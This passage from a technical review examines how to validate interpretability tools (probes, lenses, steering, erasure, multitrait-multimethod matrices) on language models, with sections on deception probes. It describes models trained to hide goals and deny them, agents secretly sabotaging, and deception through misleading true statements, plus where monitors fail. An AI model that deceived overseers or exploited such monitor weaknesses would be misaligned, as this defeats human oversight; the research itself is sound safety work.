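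The bit appears in the prompt, so even the better probe may be reading a retained copy of the text. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that varied. The probe trained on both roles could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This delay is evidence that the model computes the inferred bit, although the models in this version lied less reliably.

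Jayabahu's game also shows why the third step of the procedure freezes the probe. Llama 3.1 8B played under 14 variants of the system prompt, and most of the apparent change in its representation of the truth came from retraining the probe. When Jayabahu retrained the probe for each variant, AUROCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the representation. A single probe trained on a reference prompt ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu moved one from stated to inferred bits, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while a retrained probe reached 1.000, so it is safer to report both.

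### How much correlation a probe can tolerate

Real training sets usually contain some crossed cases. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how many a probe needs. They generated 382,459 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then resampled them so that science sentences were increasingly likely to be positive. They trained probes for each concept on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and correlated the probes' scores with the true labels.

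The probes performed consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts. Above that they got worse, though they still did better than sparse autoencoders up to about 0.9. When two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, performed consistently even in that case, as its theory predicts.

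If two labels each apply to half the cases and their correlation is ρ, then only one of the labels applies in (1 − ρ)/2 of the cases. These crossed cases make up 25% of the data at a correlation of 0.5 and 5% at 0.9. In a dataset of several hundred thousand sentences, 5% is still thousands of examples. A deception probe trained on 200 prompts would have only ten, so it would probably fail at a lower correlation than a probe trained on the larger dataset.

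Mueller and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations may not matter much for the best methods unless they are nearly complete. Klein's results on restaurant reviews are less reassuring, perhaps because the two studies used different measures. Suppose a probe returns T + 0.5N, where the target T and the nuisance N are balanced and independent. Its score still correlates with T at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, so the correlation with the target can stay high even when changes in the nuisance move the score substantially. Klein changed only the nuisance, which detects this dependence directly.

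### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels must also put every unfamiliar statement on one side or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trace this to the first of three assumptions that they consider flawed:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.
- Human labels match what the model knows. A model that has never met the name Bissau has no view on whether the city is in Congo.
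- The last token carries the whole signal.

They judge probes by five criteria. Correlation is performance on new statements from the same dataset, and generalization is performance on other datasets. Manipulation requires that adding the probe's direction changes the model's output, and locality requires that this change mainly affects the relevant words. They make little use of the fifth criterion, selectivity, in their main comparison.

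The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A third class contained statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added procedure that let the probes abstain. The standard probes also transferred poorly to other datasets. A new three-class probe that uses every token handled the invented statements best and transferred best to other datasets.

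A direction can influence a model's output without being a good measure of truth across topics. The direction from *Truth is Universal* did not meet the standard for correlation or generalization, but adding it had a standardized effect of 0.411 on the model's output, compared with 0.439 for the new probe's direction.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the "true" and "false" directions are far from opposite, and infer that models don't encode truth on a single axis. But their probes for "true" and "false" each had to exclude the invented statements too, and that requirement alone could produce this result. Suppose a model has one coordinate for truth and another for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) separates true statements from the rest, and (−1, 1) separates false ones. These directions are at right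 angles, even though true and false statements have opposite values on the truth coordinate.

A text-only classifier might also detect familiarity, another cue, from the odd spelling of "Staakess". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend further tests with natural cases, such as facts from after a model's training.

### When the cleanest dataset transfers worst

Crossing cues in artificial data can produce a clean dataset that has little to do with the natural phenomenon. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) found an example of this with chains of thought that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. They built two sets of such chains from math problems.

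For the first set, a model received the correct answer and an instruction to write a justification. The comparison texts were the same model's own correct solutions, and the instruction was left out of the probe's input. The two kinds of text therefore matched in topic, correctness and visible context. Probes could separate them in all seven models tested.

For the second set, they took problems the model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint at the right answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. This set is less controlled because the hinted texts and the genuine solutions come from different problems.

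Angdembay and colleagues then tested the probes on chains of thought that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They analyzed correct and incorrect answers separately, because 69% of the unfaithful cases had incorrect answers, and a detector could score well just by detecting wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Training data | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
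|---|---|---|
| Instructed justifications | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Unmentioned hints | 0.616 | 0.555 |

Only the result of 0.616 was significantly above chance. The cleaner set was clearly worse for incorrect answers and no better for correct ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, neither set of math problems transferred significantly, but in an exploratory test, hints on logic questions did.

On the hint data, Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.752, but a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.611, and a probe on the question alone reached 0.646. Much of the probe's success could therefore have come from differences between the problems. On the human-labeled incorrect answers, the text classifier scored 0.476 and the question-only probe 0.413, so neither baseline explains the probe's 0.616. The effect is modest and rests on 144 chains of thought, but it supports Angdembay and colleagues' recommendation to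 test a constructed dataset against natural cases before relying on it.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Text-only baselines are of little use if the text can't determine the label. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used such cases to argue that probes can detect lies from the model's state. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the context or well-known facts show whether the model's last statement is false, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages.

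Lie-detector probes target statements that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower category than deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Even a perfect probe for falsehoods would miss this kind of deception, so "deception probe" would be the wrong name for it.

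In one test environment, the best probe detected sabotage, where an agent secretly pursued a second task, with an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977. The small gap shows that most of the evidence was visible in the text.

The more demanding test used eight models that had each learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so the words alone could not identify the lie. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. No cue in the transcript explains the high scores, so they are much stronger evidence than success on ordinary test data.

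However, the probes were not clearly better than simply asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The result doesn't count against the claim that the probes read the model's internal state, since the "Yes" and "No" probabilities also come from that state.

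Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model on which the probe's AUROC was 0.63 may not have believed it had the goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behavior. Their explanation is plausible, but they questioned the label only after the probe had failed. Running the same check on the seven other models would show whether their labels are accurate.

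Training also left a cue inside the models. Each had practiced denying its own goal but not the others' goals, so a probe that detected practiced denials would do well without detecting beliefs. An eighth model trained for this study had a goal that applied only to business customers. The probe caught its false denials to those customers with an AUROC of 0.997 but rarely flagged denials to free users, for whom the model behaved as if it had no such goal. That result fits both explanations, because the model had practiced the denial only with business customers. To separate them, researchers could train a model to deny a goal that it doesn't have. If the probe flagged that denial, it would be detecting practice, since the denial would be true.

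## Testing whether the model uses what the tool reads

A probe can pass every crossed test and still read something that has no effect on the model's behavior. For example, the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues may detect that a model believes its own denial is false, but the model might give the same denial without that belief. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that information can be decoded from the claim that the model uses it, and researchers usually test the second claim by changing the activation.

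### Information the model had no reason to use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the problem by making a property useless for a task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which tense varied.

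They then trained probes to predict the tense of other sentences. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.9% accurate when the network had been trained with varied tense and 82.8% accurate when it had been trained with fixed tense, where guessing gives 50%. The probe couldn't have memorized each verb's tense, because the test verbs did not occur in its training data. Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still about the same for both versions.

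Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe could detect even random noise. In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, and the probe could tell which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, so spare capacity may be part of the explanation. Unused information can also persist in a transformer because each layer adds to a running sum, and earlier contents stay there unless a layer cancels them.

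### Three criteria for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a test for each of three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept.

| Criterion | What must hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses that information for its task | Make probes less certain about the property; the output should get worse in an expected way |
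| Misrepresentation | An activation can represent the property wrongly | On an input the system gets wrong, move the probes' prediction to the true label; the output should improve |

Erasing information can cause general damage to a model, so the test is whether the output changes in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If erasing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output has changed but it still treats the subject as singular.

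Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether the model accepts the sentence.

Both interventions should leave information about other properties nearly unchanged, which researchers can check with probes for those properties. Because researchers can't know how the model's later layers decode the target property, Harding requires the change to show up in every plausible successful probe, and suggests training several as an approximation.

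Two later papers dispute parts of this scheme. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects to defining representation relative to one task, because that makes explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant when the construct is belief. The correction test is still useful to someone who rejects the criterion, because few arbitrary changes will repair a particular error, while many can make an output worse.

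### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the last layer of BERT in four steps.

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the component of each activation along the probe's weights. For a single direction w, this replaces h with h − (w·h / w·w)w. If w is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4).
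3. Train a new probe on the result and remove its directions too. Repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model predict words from the cleaned activations, and compare its accuracy with the original.

The experiment has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. The other gives the model the correct label as an extra input and retrains the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions. Before any removal, the model predicted words with 94% accuracy.

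| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
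| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The clearest evidence that the model uses what a probe reads is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing this information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. A probe could read phrase boundaries nearly as easily, with accuracies of 85% and 83% compared with 59% for guessing, but removing them did not lower performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09.

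Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their control gives little support for this conclusion. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions hurt prediction nearly as much. In a second experiment, where the word to predict was hidden from the model, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal.

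Finding no effect for phrase boundaries is also a narrow result. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it removed the information from the last layer, so earlier layers may already have used it. The results in the table also come from tests in which the model could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

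### Steering with an edited description

Erasure tests whether the model's behavior requires the information, while steering tests whether changing the activation is enough to change the behavior. Adding the probe's direction always raises the probe's own score, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes.

A verbalizer can also supply the direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description from their natural language autoencoder, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the scaled difference between the two to the model's activation.

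In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. Steering only at the line-break token changed the rhyme about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

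In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description and steered the model at the token that closed the formula. The model still always answered with a number, but it gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random vector had a smaller effect.

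The experiment with numbers is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model uses. In the couplet, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" doesn't include a new answer. To get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd number, the model has to combine the changed information with the rest of the prompt.

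A vector for "penalty" might instead make the model more obedient in general, which would also produce odd numbers because the user asked for them. One could check this with a prompt in which odd numbers are rewarded and the user also asks for one. The model should switch to even numbers if the vector changes what it takes to be rewarded, and keep giving odd numbers if the vector only makes it more obedient.

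### Exchanging two concepts

A swap replaces one concept with another and predicts a specific new answer. Gurnee and colleagues used it to test the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The three interventions give different results:

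| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Erase "spider" | (0, 1, 7) |
| Steer toward "ant" by 4 | (5, 5, 7) |
| Swap "spider" and "ant" | (1, 5, 7) |

Steering leaves "spider" in place, so later layers receive both animals. The swap exchanges the two values and leaves everything else alone. Real lens directions are not at right angles, so the researchers first solve for the two coordinates c = V⁺h, where the columns of V are the two directions and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. They then set

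h′ = h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. They do this at every token position, in a band of middle layers.

The correct answer to one prompt was the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this made the corresponding new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

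The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17 percent earlier in the model, which is evidence that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

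Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether directions found without the lens would work as well. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intermediate concept and split it into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens coordinates at their normal values. So the remainder seems to affect the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the concept along lens directions. A probe could read the concept well from this remainder, even though most of it has little effect on the answer.

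Whether the model uses a concept can also depend on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in four tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it ("García Márquez" became "Hugo"). The model could still continue the passage in Spanish and notice a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, answers to the first two tasks changed to match the swap almost every time, while the other two hardly changed.

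This result supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. A monitor that reads "Spanish" would be right in all four cases, but in two of them the word would not explain what the model did. The model must still have some information about the language to write Spanish, so the swap shows only that writing Spanish does not depend on the lens direction.

Swaps succeeded less often when the same pair of concepts was used for several questions. For example, the researchers exchanged "France" and "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens, partly because exchanging two small values hardly changes the activation. Failures with number words are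 therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use numbers.

### The best direction for reading may be poor for steering

Researchers often steer with a direction that they found by training a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this practice on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions given by

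w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how much activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w points along the difference of means. As λ gets smaller, w gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

The two purposes can conflict. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of two independent coordinates, with a within-class variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), which has an AUROC of 0.67 if the scores are normally distributed. With λ at 0, the direction is (1/9, 1), which raises the AUROC to 0.77 because it gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate. But if the model's behavior depends on that coordinate, a push along (1/9, 1) moves the coordinate less than a sixth as far as a push of the same length along (1, 1).

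For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best directions for steering were always closer to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means when both changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. On sentiment, the two steered about equally well. The best directions for reading and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

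A weak steering effect from the best probe is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, and researchers should try steering with the difference of means before drawing that conclusion. If that works, it still doesn't show that the model uses the particular direction the probe reads.

### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*) found cases where steering worked even though a lens could not read the answer. The study used function vectors. Each vector is the average activation after 15 examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, minus the average activation on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

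Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks in each of six models, counting accuracy above 10% as success for either method. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering succeeded but the lens did not place the right answer among its top ten words at any layer. The reverse happened in three. A nonlinear probe, checked with a control task, could read the answer in five of the ten cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried could read it in the other five.

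The vectors may still have content despite these results. The lens was used to search the unsteered activations for an answer such as "cold", but the vector may carry an instruction such as "give the opposite". The model may not have begun to compute "cold" until the vector was added. Steering also worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers usually became readable only at layers 28 to 32, so the model had many layers left in which to carry out the instruction.

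Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion by steering toward an answer instead of a task. One vector pushed prompts whose answer was London toward "Paris". Across 24 pairs of answer classes and five models, the logit lens's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering. Lens accuracy also predicted which layers would work best for steering, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

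On Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe identified more than 70% of the answers at layer 15, where the logit lens identified none. Steering near this depth had little or no effect, but it worked at late layers, where the lens could identify the answers. The probe's success was therefore a poor predictor of where steering would work.

Some of this agreement between lens and steering is built into the measurements. The lens applies the model's output matrix to the activation, and a vector added in a late layer changes the answer largely through the same matrix. Both measures also rise with depth, and when Billa controlled for layer in an analysis of five broader kinds of question, the correlation fell to 0.51. All the answers were single tokens, so it remains open whether a lens can predict steering for something like deception, which has no one-word answer.

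Together, the two studies suggest that a lens is a reasonable guide to steering toward a particular word. They give no reason to reject a steering result for a task or disposition just because a lens finds nothing.

### Does the intervention create a state the model never enters?

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the resulting behavior may reveal little about ordinary use. The most common control is a random vector of the same length as the one used for the edit. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched vectors by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral, unrelated sentences.

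They steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly, and used random vectors as a control. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering turned 44%, 30% and 18% more into refusals. Random vectors turned only 7%, 9% and 1% more into refusals, so most of this effect was specific to the direction. On another set of errors, where the right answer had appeared in at least one of five other attempts, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%, while random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the control, the corrections from steering might have looked like recovered knowledge.

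Beating a random vector is a fairly low standard, because a model may ignore most random directions. A vector for an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length, would be a harder comparison. Researchers should also measure whether the intervention harms unrelated abilities. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. General damage to the model would not easily explain that difference, or why replacing "spider" with "ant" should produce the answer 6, the number of legs an ant has.

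### Does it activate a dormant pathway?

Makelov and colleagues (2023), whom Nadaf cites, showed that steering can work through dormant pathways, which are disconnected from the place where the information appears to be. This can happen even when the steering vector has the right length and a plausible direction.

A researcher who edits an activation along a direction that reads a concept can wrongly conclude that the model uses the concept. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but any other value would change the output. The direction (1, 1) reads the concept perfectly, with a score of 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (−1, 0). Subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 0) gives (0, −1), which changes the score from 1 to −1. The output also changes, but only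 because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Erasing the direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which can mislead in the same way.

Replacing the whole activation with one from a real text without the concept would reveal this error, but a random vector wouldn't. The replacement (−1, 0) leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the output stays the same. A partial swap that has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation is therefore suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues ran a check of this kind on one arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Transplanting activations between runs had its effects at the same depths. Checking the lens swaps in general would require comparing partial and complete replacement on the same questions.

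### Does the success come from a flexible map?

Some methods test a proposed explanation by fitting a map between it and the model's activations, then using the map to decide how to edit the model. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible map can make such tests succeed even on a network with random weights. A probe that learns its task by itself poses a similar problem. If every prompt has a different activation, a powerful enough map could do the reasoning itself by recovering the prompt, working out which answer the explanation predicts, and inserting the activation of another prompt that produces that answer.

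One defense is to restrict the map and fit it without using the intervention's results. A difference of means meets this requirement, as do the Jacobian lens directions, which come from a thousand ordinary prompts. Running the whole procedure on a randomly initialized copy of the model shows how much success the map can produce by itself.

Searching over settings also adds flexibility, even when the map is simple. Nadaf reports the best steering accuracy found across all layers and at least eight strengths, which favors steering in a comparison with the lens. Sadeghi and Becker chose their best steering direction on one half of the test data and tested it on the other. On truthfulness, its apparent advantage over the difference of means then did not meet their preset standard in any of the three models.

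## Comparing several concepts and several tools in one matrix

Steering can show that a model's behavior depends on the direction a probe reads. It doesn't show whether a different kind of tool would agree with the probe, or whether two tools' scores for the same concept correlate more strongly than one tool's scores for different concepts. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed answering both questions by measuring several traits with several methods in the same people and putting every correlation between the scores in one table.

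One of their examples comes from a study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated at 0.48, which looks like modest support for both. But in the wheel, hunger correlated with thirst at 0.87, about as high as the reliabilities of the two scores (0.83 and 0.92) allowed. The 0.48 alone would not have shown that the wheel hardly distinguished hunger from thirst. A rat's score on the wheel probably depended mostly on how much it tended to run.

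Campbell and Fiske treat every score as a trait-method unit, whose variation comes partly from the trait and partly from the method. For language models, the traits become concepts, the methods become readout tools, and the people become transcripts. Each correlation shows whether transcripts that score high on one measure also score high on another.

### An invented matrix for three concepts and three tools

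The figures below are invented. A probe, a lens and a verbalizer each score the same transcripts for three concepts: being tested (T), deceiving (D) and harmful topic (H). The lens score comes from a fixed list of words, and a judge model turns each of the verbalizer's descriptions into a number.

| | Probe T | Probe D | Probe H | Lens T | Lens D | Lens H | Verb. T | Verb. D | Verb. H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
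| Probe T | (0.90) | | | | | | | | |
| Probe D | 0.60 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| Probe H | 0.35 | 0.40 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
| Lens T | **0.45** | 0.28 | 0.15 | (0.60) | | | | | |
| Lens D | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.18 | 0.30 | (0.60) | | | | |
| Lens H | 0.14 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.22 | 0.26 | (0.70) | | | |
| Verb. T | **0.42** | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.33** | 0.21 | 0.15 | (0.75) | | |
| Verb. D | 0.31 | **0.44** | 0.24 | 0.20 | **0.32** | 0.18 | 0.50 | (0.75) | |
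| Verb. H | 0.18 | 0.22 | **0.55** | 0.12 | 0.17 | **0.45** | 0.35 | 0.38 | (0.80) |

The table has four kinds of entry:

- The reliability diagonal, in parentheses, shows how well each score repeats when the researcher measures the same concept again with the same tool.
- The three validity diagonals, in bold, contain correlations between different tools for the same concept.
- The triangles just below the reliabilities contain correlations between different concepts scored by the same tool, such as the 0.60 between the probe's scores for "being tested" and "deceiving". Campbell and Fiske call these heterotrait-monomethod values.
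- The remaining entries, on either side of each validity diagonal, are correlations between different concepts scored by different tools. These are the heterotrait-heteromethod values.

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a table. The first concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity.

1. The values on the validity diagonals should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further work. Here they range from 0.32 to 0.55, so the tools agree to some extent on every concept.
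2. Each validity value should exceed the other values in its row and column within the same block of two tools. For "being tested", the probe and lens correlate at 0.45. The values to beat are 0.28 and 0.15 in the row and 0.25 and 0.14 in the column, so this criterion holds, as it does for the other eight validity values.
3. A score should correlate more strongly with another tool's score for the same concept than with the same tool's scores for other concepts. The probe's score for "being tested" correlates at only 0.45 with the lens and 0.42 with the verbalizer, but at 0.60 with the probe's own score for "deceiving". The criterion fails.
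4. The concepts should relate to each other in the same pattern everywhere. In all nine triangles, "being tested" and "deceiving" have the highest correlation and "being tested" and "harmful topic" the lowest, so this criterion holds.

The third criterion also fails for the probe's "deceiving" score and for the verbalizer's scores on both concepts, but it holds for "harmful topic" with every tool. A researcher could keep the harmful-topic probe but would need to rebuild the other two, which may fail because their training prompts share an adversarial style. Their failure means that the probe's readings for "being tested" and "deceiving" distinguish the two concepts less clearly than their names suggest. It is not a reason to abandon a measure, since Campbell and Fiske report that the third criterion usually fails in psychology too.

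A researcher with only the probe might have concluded from the 0.60 correlation that models deceive more when they recognize a test. Campbell and Fiske describe how a similar mistake could arise in a study of attitudes toward authority. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, as one would expect if people had a general attitude toward authority. When one attitude came from the interview and the other from a checklist, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08.

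### Correcting for unreliability

The comparison between 0.45 and 0.60 is unfair to the lens, because an unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, report that early critics of the 1959 criteria therefore suggested correcting the whole matrix for unreliability. The correction divides each correlation by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

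corrected r = r / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

The probe has a reliability of 0.90 for both concepts, and the lens has a reliability of 0.60 for "being tested". The agreement between probe and lens becomes 0.45 / √(0.90 × 0.60), or 0.61. The probe's correlation between "being tested" and "deceiving" becomes 0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.90), or 0.67. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06, but the third criterion is still not met. It would be met if the lens's reliability were below about 0.51, so an error in estimating that reliability could change the result.

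The corrected values also give a rough estimate of method variance. When the probe measures one concept and the lens measures the other, "being tested" and "deceiving" correlate at 0.25 and 0.28, or 0.34 and 0.38 after correction. The two concepts seem somewhat related in these transcripts. The rest of the 0.67 correlation found when the probe measures both, about 0.3, probably comes from the shared method.

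The correction assumes that errors in the two scores are independent, which is often false when both scores come from the same tool. Suppose the researcher rewrites the training prompts and finds that the probe's reliability is 0.50 instead of 0.90. The corrected agreement with the lens is then 0.82, but the corrected correlation between the probe's two scores is 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.20, which is impossible. Both scores probably depend on the same quirks of wording, so their errors are correlated. Campbell and Fiske note that correlated errors raise correlations within a method, while independent errors lower those between methods.

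The choice of transcripts also affects every entry. If nearly all of them are safety tests, the scores for "being tested" hardly vary, and their reliability and correlations fall. Campbell and Fiske consider a narrow range more serious when it affects some traits but not others. A set of transcripts with many harmful topics but few real users would make the tools look good at reading topics and bad at reading test awareness, however well they actually read each.

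### When do two tools count as different methods?

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements made in the most similar way possible, and validity is agreement between two made in the most different ways possible. The more two readout tools have in common, the more their correlation reflects reliability rather than validity.

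| Measures that agree | What they share | A more independent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and steering vector from the same prompts | Prompts, labels and any cue that accompanies the concept in them | A steering vector from prompts that someone else wrote |
| Two verbalizers graded by one judge | The judge's way of interpreting vague descriptions | Different judges, or fixed answer options |
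| Two linear probes with different training prompts | The activations and the type of classifier | A probe and a lens fitted without concept labels |
| A self-rating and a probe read at the token that produces it | The activation at that token | A probe read before the question |

If the deceptive prompts used to build a probe and a steering vector are longer than the honest ones, length will influence both tools. Their agreement is then closer to a measure of reliability than of validity, even though one tool reads activations and the other changes them.

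A comparison can still be useful despite shared method variance, but only if the shared error affects all concepts alike. If two verbalizers share a lenient judge that gives any dramatic description a high score on every concept, all the correlations between them rise. A validity value of 0.45 might become 0.60, while the values around it go from 0.25 to 0.40. Campbell and Fiske point out that the gap between the validity value and its neighbors still shows relative validity. But if the judge treats the word "scenario" as a sign of testing, the error raises agreement on "being tested" without changing the other correlations, so it looks the same as convergent validity.

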